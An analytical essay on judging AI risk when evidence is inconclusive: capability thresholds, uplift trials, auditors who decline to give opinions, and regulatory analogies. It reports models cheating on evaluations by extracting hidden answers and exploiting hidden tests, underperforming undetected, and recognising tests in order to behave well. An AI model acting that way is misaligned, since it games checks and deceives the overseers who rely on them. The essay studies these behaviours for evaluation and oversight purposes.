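*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's answers, so it works even when a provider does not return log probabilities, as many do not. The method uses prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, because even a tiny change to the model will usually break the tie. Three answers to such a prompt will all agree a quarter of the time even if the model has not changed, so the team combined several prompts and counted only differences that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes among 53 hosted models. Together AI's public change log directly confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

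A clean result from either test is weaker evidence. The first team found no change in OpenAI's 19 hosted models in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per model per year, even if the test catches every change. Both tests also look for changes that affect most requests. At the August 2025 rate of 0.8% of requests misrouted, a monitor that sent Sonnet 4 one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and its averages would hardly have changed.

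## Capability thresholds that developers could not rule out

Before releasing a model, its developer must determine whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a well-defended network. Nobody has yet used the model for either, so the developer has no record of harm and must infer the answer from tests.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic then has to apply its ASL-3 standard, which includes tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers.

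According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the higher standard also applies to a model that the company has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Whoever wants to release the model without the safeguard must therefore show that it isn't needed, whereas companies usually add a safeguard once someone has shown a need for it. OpenAI has acted on similar doubts.

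| Decision | Evidence | Recorded finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Clearly better than an earlier model on stand-ins for weapons work | Need for ASL-3 neither established nor ruled out | Release with ASL-3 protections |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A small gain over models already close to the threshold | No "definitive evidence" of High biological capability | Release with the safeguards for High |
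| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | A few days of internal tests, plus expert opinion | Critical cyber capability not ruled out | Pause internal work that did not meet stricter controls |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Critical threshold met | Plan a release with stronger safeguards and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities |

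### Claude Opus 4

Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic also ran a trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups of eight to ten people had up to two days. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer, the control group scored 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each give or take 13 points. The ratio of the two scores, called "uplift", was 2.53, and Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8.

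The groups were too small to show whether the model's uplift was above or below 2.8. Even if the 13 points are the spread among individual participants, which is a generous reading, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If Anthropic had treated any result below 2.8 as acceptable, it would have passed Opus 4 on data also compatible with a clear failure.

Other evidence pointed towards less risk. The Stack quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". But testers also saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, so "not determined" was an accurate summary of the evidence as a whole.

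Anthropic was less clear about whether it had to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4. It presented them as a precaution that its policy allowed, but the rule in the same announcement requires them for any model not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

Anthropic also found that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4 standard. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic's policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic had promised a definition, was outdated. That may be so, but readers cannot judge Anthropic's finding without a public definition of ASL-4.

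### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives mixed evidence on whether ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, had reached it. The agent scored higher than the other models tested at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. It was no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments.

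SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked the agent ten hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison favours the newer model because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. In two other tests, the agent scored below o3, but those scores are almost no evidence of safety because its software had apparently changed during the testing and it had begun to answer after a few seconds of reasoning.

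OpenAI argued mainly that several recent gains in ability, each of which might look minor, could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a good reason for precaution. Suppose that each of five successive models raises novices' success rate by four percentage points, and that the developer's test can detect only differences above ten points. If the developer compares each model with the previous one, it will probably find no significant change in any of the five comparisons, even though the success rate rises by 20 points overall. Comparing novices who use each model with novices who have no AI would reveal the increase.

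OpenAI's system card for its next major model, GPT-5, uses almost the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence. Readers cannot tell from the two sentences whether the evidence had become stronger.

### GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it could not rule out this level of capability, but it published no test results at the time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 18 August,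 OpenAI still called its evidence "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives much more specific evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user administrator access on a hardened operating system.

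A working attack proves an ability far more directly than a high score on biology questions. But the first condition requires "many" critical systems, and the published examples don't quite establish it because they cover only a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. OpenAI may have had further results that it didn't publish. OpenAI does not say which of the two conditions Astra met, though its plain-language summary matches the first.

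The provisional finding of 7 August led to more testing and a definite answer 25 days later. OpenAI tightened many of its controls in the meantime, without waiting for the answer. It also paused certain training for two weeks that summer, but it attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra took no part, rather than to the threshold.

### A trial with no significant difference

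A definite answer is harder to get in biology, where researchers have to watch people work in a laboratory for weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus leading AI models (77 people). The models included Claude Opus 4, and all ran without the filters that block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

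Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chance of finding no significant difference was therefore 64% if AI doubled the odds, compared with about 95% if it had no effect. Someone who thought these two cases equally likely beforehand should still put the chance of a doubling at 40% after seeing a nonsignificant result.

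The team then pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, an analysis it had not planned before seeing the data. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. These results are suggestive, but the same people produced all of them, so the 21 steps are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

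Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. That summary is fair only if a 2.6-fold increase, which the evidence does not rule out, would not be substantial. It would be better to record that the evidence is insufficient to decide whether uplift is zero or moderate, and that it counts against anything much larger. The result applies only to models from mid-2025 and to novices with four hours of training in using them, and the team warns against using it as a worst-case estimate.

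### How to show that uplift is negligible

Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which tests whether the data can overturn the assumption that AI gives no benefit. To show that uplift is negligible, researchers have to test the opposite assumption, that AI multiplies success by at least some margin *M*. They can claim a negligible effect only if the whole confidence interval lies below *M*.

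Researchers must choose the margin *M* before seeing any results and explain why a smaller uplift would be acceptable. Otherwise, they could choose a margin that gives the conclusion they want. Hong and colleagues could have reported that uplift was below the limit with a margin of 2.8, the figure from Anthropic's planning trial, but not with a margin of 2. The 2.8 figure applied to written plans, and nobody has shown that it suits laboratory work.

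The margin determines how many people the trial needs. If a fraction *p* of novices succeeds with or without AI, an 80% chance of getting the 95% interval below *M* requires roughly

*n* = 15.7(1 − *p*) / [*p*(ln *M*)²]

people in each group. At the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, a margin of 2 needs about 460 people per group, and a margin of 1.5 needs about 1,350.

Easier tasks can be tested with far fewer people. In the internet group, 55.3% succeeded at cell culture, and at that rate, testing against a margin of 1.5 takes only about 77 people per group, almost the same number Hong and colleagues had. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.97 to 1.60, so the test would have failed to rule out a ratio above 1.5. Cell culture is also only one step towards a weapon, so passing the test on that task alone would not have been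 very reassuring.

Researchers also have to decide in advance how participants will use the models and how to count those who drop out. Careless participants tend to hide a benefit, which makes it harder to prove the claim in a superiority trial but easier to prove that an effect is negligible. This is a serious concern here because 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

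A third group with an experienced tutor would test whether the trial could detect useful help from any source. If the tutor made no measurable difference, the trial was too weak to do so, and its result on AI would not count as a clearance.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The best argument for precaution is that such evidence takes a long time to gather. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025. Hong and colleagues published their results nine months later and still could not say whether models of that generation gave novices a moderate advantage. A developer that waited for proof before adding safeguards would have left the public exposed for all that time and learned little. OpenAI's Boaz Barak admitted that the company could not be sure ChatGPT agent would enable a novice, but thought it "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The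 Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praises OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence.

The objection to "cannot rule out" is that it fits almost any model, because no test reduces a probability to zero. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" is better because it implies a margin of safety, but it leaves the size of that margin to judgement. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked exactly how Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 4.

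A developer that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a capability threshold could report the probability that it has. Let *p* be that probability, *C* the cost of the safeguards and *H* the harm they would prevent if the model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards are worth having when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If *H* is 50 times *C*, the developer should add them at any probability above 2%. At 3%, it should add them and also tell readers that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, which neither "cannot rule out" nor "precautionary" conveys.

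*C* is not zero, either. On a deliberately difficult test set, about 35% of the answers that OpenAI's biology monitor flagged were false alarms, and the monitor still missed 16% of the dangerous ones. Most of the burden falls on researchers doing legitimate work. That burden still seems small beside a pandemic, and a developer can remove a filter much more easily than it can take back knowledge that a weapon-maker has already obtained. In all three cases the developers were right to act, but they should have said more about how likely they thought it was that the model had crossed the threshold.

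### Reached, not reached and treated as reached

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Its recent system cards, the documents that accompany each model, record several different conclusions about whether models have reached these thresholds.

| Wording | Model and threshold |
|---|---|
| "Likely crossed" | Claude Mythos Preview, CB-1 |
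| Treated as having the capability | Claude Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, CB-1 |
| Judged not to cross | Claude Mythos 5, CB-2 |
| "Meets" | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold |

*Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, explains that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic made the change partly because models had improved. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of Anthropic's tests, and a test cannot show that a model is below a threshold if the model gets full marks on it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already written that the previous process "is breaking down", although he agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3.

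Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 uses wording like "treated as having" for CB-1, and Anthropic used it again when it gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. The wording is honest, but it describes a decision, so it would be true both of a model that has almost certainly crossed the threshold and of one with a 3% chance of having done so. A card could avoid this by recording the likelihood and the decision separately, for instance as "CB-1: probably reached" and "Safeguards: applied".

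Anthropic was more informative about CB-2. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the card that covers Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. gentic.news reports that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds anyway. gentic.news also argues that gaps in measurement push developers towards recording "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would correct this. Such levels would help if each had its own test. Otherwise, developers would have more thresholds and still be unable to tell whether a model had crossed them.

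A finding of "not crossed" also depends on how the threshold is defined. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic had recently rewritten CB-2. The earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new one concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, which sounds considerably harder. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might have crossed the earlier threshold, so a card that reports "not crossed" should quote the version it used.

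Developers may soon need more than low test scores to support a negative finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that this happened in adversarial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake a working attack, so a developer that relies on low scores from a model that can underperform undetected also needs evidence that the model was trying.

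## Auditors who cannot give an opinion

Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 for misalignment in January 2026 but declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic printed Apollo's explanation in the model's system card the following month. Apollo had received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. In preliminary tests, it saw no "egregious misalignment", but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo decided it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time. It added that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

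Apollo needed that last sentence because its tests had found no egregious misalignment, and without it Anthropic could truthfully have quoted that as an independent tester's finding. Apollo was in effect telling readers not to change their estimate of the risk because of the tests. The summary does not say how many runs there were, describe the scenarios or report how often the model mentioned tests, so readers cannot check Apollo's judgement.

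Lack of time was part of the problem. Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February, at most 11 days after Apollo received the second version. Apollo needed new experiments because the model was aware of tests, but the release schedule left no time for them.

Anthropic also lost confidence in one of its own tests, which was meant to show whether Opus 4.6 could time a rare harmful act to escape notice in testing and succeed after release. The test plainly failed to bring out the model's real ability, and Anthropic had no other test ready. A model with this skill could pass an alignment test and still be dangerous, so Anthropic lacked a measurement that would have helped readers judge any clean result.

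### Why recognising a test weakens a clean result

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can lower the probability that an audit detects misbehavior. A model that would misbehave in real use may behave well when it recognizes a test.

AISI also tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days and found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. AISI measured awareness in three ways.

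| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| When asked, picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| When asked, recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less often than the older models but was better at recognising them. A reviewer who searched its transcripts only for such remarks would have concluded that test awareness was falling. Apollo saw frequent remarks in its own tests of the model, so the rate probably also depends heavily on the test. The 45.5% score is hard to interpret because a model that called everything a test would score 100%, and AISI's summary omits how often Opus 4.6 mistook a real conversation for a test. In the comparison of two conversations, guessing would score 50%, so the 80% score is better evidence that the model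 can recognise tests.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model recognises every scenario as a test than if it recognises only some. Suppose a misaligned model recognises a random 45.5% of scenarios as tests and would misbehave in half of those it takes to be real. It would misbehave in about 27% of all scenarios, and a suite of 20 would have a 99.8% chance of catching it at least once. But the scenarios in a suite often share an author, a style and a set of invented files. If a model that recognises one of them recognises them all, a thousand more runs add almost no evidence. A cautious model could also misbehave only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. AISI lists this possibility among the limits of its result.

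Anthropic tried to measure the effect directly. It identified patterns of internal activity that differ between prompts about tests and prompts about other situations, then suppressed them while an automated auditor probed the model. Suppressing one of these patterns moderately increased the rate of misaligned behaviour, to above Opus 4.5's usual rate but below Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing the other patterns, or random patterns used as controls, had much smaller effects.

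Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may cooperate with misuse more readily in real use than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a malicious request, in which case it would do the same in real use. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and an effect from one pattern among several is weak evidence for either.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows where an auditor's doubt belongs in a finding. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of sabotage, and METR graded 15 of its claims separately. METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The only claim it graded "Uncertain" was that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment. METR accepted the result of the search but was unsure the search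 would have found such goals if they existed.

METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Apollo had no such evidence when it made its decision.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also spoil a test by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the time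 horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half working years.

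Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success equates finding the answer with doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

The intervals cover only the uncertainty that remains once METR has chosen a rule. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would think the measurement fairly good. More runs of the same tasks would narrow each interval but would not show which rule was right. METR would do better to repair the tasks that Sol exploited and run Sol on them again. It could also change the instructions, since it believes their wording affects how often models cheat.

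METR nevertheless gave an opinion on the risk. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable basis for a provisional opinion, but the scores came from the company under review, and a trend is poor evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it. METR's conclusion also does not cover the claim in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that Sol is below the lower High threshold.

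METR was somewhat reassured because Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly, and OpenAI had caught incidents and shared them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether they have, since the auditor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

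OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Opinions and disclaimers in financial auditing

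International Standard on Auditing 705 sets the terms financial auditors use when they can't give a clean opinion on a company's accounts. The term they use depends on whether they have found an error or lack evidence, and on how widely the problem could affect the accounts.

| Problem | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
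| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts as a whole are misleading. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why.

Apollo's statement is effectively a disclaimer. The problem was pervasive because evaluation awareness could have affected every behavioural test in the same way. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report describes a confined gap. Anthropic's scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power failed on 4% of them. After Anthropic did a basic human check that these were no more worrying than the rest, METR treated the remaining doubt as minor.

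The standard has two other rules that AI auditors could usefully adopt. First, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not add a clean opinion on one part of them, because that would contradict the disclaimer. Apollo's remark about egregious misalignment comes close to doing this, though its final sentence prevents readers from taking it as a clean opinion. Second, the auditor must still report any other serious problem it knows about. METR did this when it reported Sol's cheating and concealment alongside a measurement it did not trust.

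Auditors also distinguish two strengths of assurance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. With reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fairly presented. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

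Limited assurance resembles "no harm found", but the auditor must follow a professional standard when looking for problems. It differs from a disclaimer because the auditor has completed the planned work and gives a conclusion, though one weaker than a full audit opinion. An AI evaluator that writes "we found no evidence" after its tests have broken down has given no assurance.

### What proposals for AI audits offer

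*Frontier AI Auditing* calls its lowest level, AAL-1, limited assurance, and gives sample conclusions for three higher ones.

| Level | Sample conclusion, in brief | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-2, moderate | Auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
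| AAL-3, high | Auditors can see all major training runs, and none above an agreed size went undisclosed | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year and are not yet feasible.

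Apollo had less time before publication than the few weeks typical of AAL-1. At AAL-2 it would have had months, and could have used the model's internal activity to look for behaviour meant to mislead testers. That would probably have helped. But an assurance level describes only how thoroughly the auditor looked, and an auditor with full access for a year could still be unable to answer a question.

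The proposal requires auditors to report their reservations and anything excluded from the audit, including material the company refused to provide. But its list of what a report should contain includes no set form for withholding an opinion. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the proposal recommends that auditors make "adverse inferences", citing ISA 705 as a precedent.

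ISA 705 is milder than that. If a company withholds evidence, the auditor qualifies its opinion, disclaims it or resigns. It may give an adverse opinion only if it has evidence that the accounts are wrong. The milder rule is better for findings, because a developer's refusal to share evidence does not prove that its model is dangerous. A regulator or customer can still decide that nobody should use a model whose developer withholds the evidence.

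*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Discovery Certification Protocol that allows an undecided verdict, though it is for scientific claims rather than safety. The protocol tests whether an AI agent's result depended on its experiments by giving fresh agents the same starting information but no new measurements. The possible verdicts are Pass, Refuted, Inconclusive and Not evaluated.

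If one fresh agent matches the result under the rules, the main claim is refuted. The claim passes only if all of a number of attempts, fixed in advance, fail. In two of the audits, all 96 attempts failed, which puts the upper limit on an agent's chance of success at 4.7%, with 99% confidence. If an alternative route succeeded 1% of the time, all 96 attempts would still miss it in 38% of such audits.

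An Inconclusive verdict comes with one of two reasons. Both of these audits were inconclusive on a further question, the effect of truthful experimental feedback. In one, the team could analyse only 59 of 60 pairs of control runs, so the reason was "audit incomplete". The other had all 60 pairs, and the reason was "statistical uncertainty". From the reason, the next auditor can tell whether to complete the missing work or do more runs. Ning and colleagues audited their own demonstrations and issued no formal certificates.

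Neither reason quite describes what went wrong for METR or Apollo. METR could have completed every planned run and many more without learning how to score the cheating. Apollo's tests may not have shown how Opus 4.6 behaves when it believes a situation is real. Safety audits need a third reason, such as "test not valid", so the next auditor knows to design a different test.

"Not evaluated" would also be useful when a model changes. Gomez and colleagues note that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date quickly as new prompting methods and attacks appear, while assurance about a company's governance lasts longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A lapsed pass should become "not evaluated" for the new version, because readers may overlook an old date beside the word "pass".

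*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) specifies what a company must do when an audit has no result. Under its scheme, auditors meet the people responsible for a piece of AI research and question them to see whether they understand it. If the meeting does not take place within the time allowed, the auditors record "Unable to Assess". The company must then keep the work under the restrictions that follow a failed audit until the meeting happens.

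This is a good rule because the team gains nothing by avoiding the meeting but isn't falsely recorded as having failed. The scheme is less helpful if the meeting takes place and the auditors still can't decide, since their only options are a pass, a conditional pass and a failure.

### When "inconclusive" is the safe answer

An auditor that can report "inconclusive" can protect itself by always doing so. Nobody can then show that it cleared a dangerous model or condemned a safe one, and it avoids offending a developer that may hire it again.

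Forensic scientists have debated this problem for years. Firearm examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun, and may answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive". Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science* (2020) that studies of examiners' accuracy were unreliable because they counted inconclusive answers as correct or left them out. Either way, an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would never be recorded as making an error.

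A 2014 study by Baldwin and colleagues for the US Ames Laboratory shows how much it matters how inconclusive answers are counted. Its 218 examiners gave 2,178 answers about cartridge cases from different guns. Of these, 1,421 correctly ruled out a common gun, 22 wrongly identified one, and 735 were inconclusive.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
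| Left out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

METR faced the same three choices with Sol's cheating, and it published the results of all three. Studies of examiners should also publish all three, because the same answers can produce a figure of 1.0% or 34.8%, depending on the choice.

Alex Biedermann and Kyriakos Kotsoglou replied in 2021 that calling an inconclusive decision an error is a contradiction in terms. They have a point, since an examiner who reaches no conclusion has not said anything false about the gun. The 34.8% is not the rate at which examiners would implicate an innocent person. But an inconclusive answer can still harm a suspect by depriving him of evidence in his favour, if the marks were clear enough for a competent examiner to eliminate the gun.

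In the study, examiners called 33.7% of the different-gun comparisons inconclusive, but only 11 of 1,090 same-gun comparisons, or 1.0%. Part of the gap probably reflects policy, because some laboratories do not let examiners eliminate a gun on fine marks alone. Whatever the cause, an inconclusive answer was about 33 times as likely when the guns were different, so a court that treated it as neutral would be ignoring strong evidence for the defence.

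An inconclusive safety test may also be a reason for concern. Apollo advised readers to draw no conclusion in either direction from its tests, but that is right only if well-aligned models spoil tests by recognising them about as often as misaligned models do. If misaligned models recognise tests more often, a spoilt test is some evidence of misalignment.

Removing the option of an inconclusive finding would be worse, since auditors would have to guess. Auditors should instead make the finding checkable by giving the reason for it and naming the evidence that would settle the question. Apollo gave its reason but was vague about the evidence, mentioning only "substantial further experiments".

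Evaluators could also publish how many of their assessments end without an opinion, and why. A rising rate of invalid tests would be a sign that models were outgrowing the available methods, while a very high rate of assessments without an opinion at one firm might mean that the auditor avoids commitment. But nobody should reward a low rate for its own sake, because if developers chose auditors who rarely disclaimed an opinion, auditors would feel pressure to give opinions they could not support.

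A second auditor can help show whether the first was too cautious. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If one auditor finds the evidence insufficient and another reaches a conclusion that stands up to review, the first probably gave up too early.

Blind test cases are the strongest check. Dror and Scurich also complained that examiners answer "inconclusive" more often in studies than in ordinary casework, which is a human form of evaluation awareness. The Houston Forensic Science Center addresses the general problem by mixing test cases into its firearm examiners' normal work. An oversight body could give AI auditors a mix of normal models and models that researchers had secretly trained to misbehave, much as reviewers of a transcript archive could plant known cases. It would then count missed faults, false alarms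 and inconclusive answers separately.

Such a check would need a fair number of cases. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of cases would fail, but that it takes 90 audits if only 5% would. The same arithmetic applies to testing auditors. Even at the lowest estimate for AAL-1, 17 complete audits would cost about $5 million, so an oversight body would probably have to test auditors on smaller tasks or spread the cases over several years.

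## Regulators that close a case without clearing the product

An auditor who lacks evidence can withhold an opinion and leave, but a regulator has to decide whether to keep staff investigating a product that people are still using. It often closes the case before anyone has established whether the product is defective. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, publishes a short document when it opens or closes an investigation, so readers can compare its reasons with its evidence.

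NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and may move to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that often comes before a recall. In a recall, the manufacturer must repair a safety defect, and for software an update is enough. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the repair worked.

### Waymo's driverless taxis

NHTSA began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on 13 May 2024. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) (ADS stands for "automated driving system") lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, and no injuries. Waymo's cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, apparently disobeyed traffic controls, driven into oncoming lanes and entered construction zones.

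NHTSA closed the case in July 2025 without further action. By then it had counted 367 incidents, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* and Asianet Newsable (2025). The increase from 22 incidents to 367 does not show that the cars got worse. NHTSA put the number of vehicles at 444 when it opened the case, and Waymo had over 1,500 when it closed. Investigators also find more incidents once they ask for them.

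NHTSA based the closure of its Waymo investigation on its analysis of the data and on two recalls (Shepardson, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). Waymo had filed the first recall after a car hit a utility pole. The second covered 1,212 vehicles that might hit gates and chains (NHTSA, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*, 2025). Neither recall dealt with traffic controls or construction zones, and press accounts of the closure give no separate finding on either.

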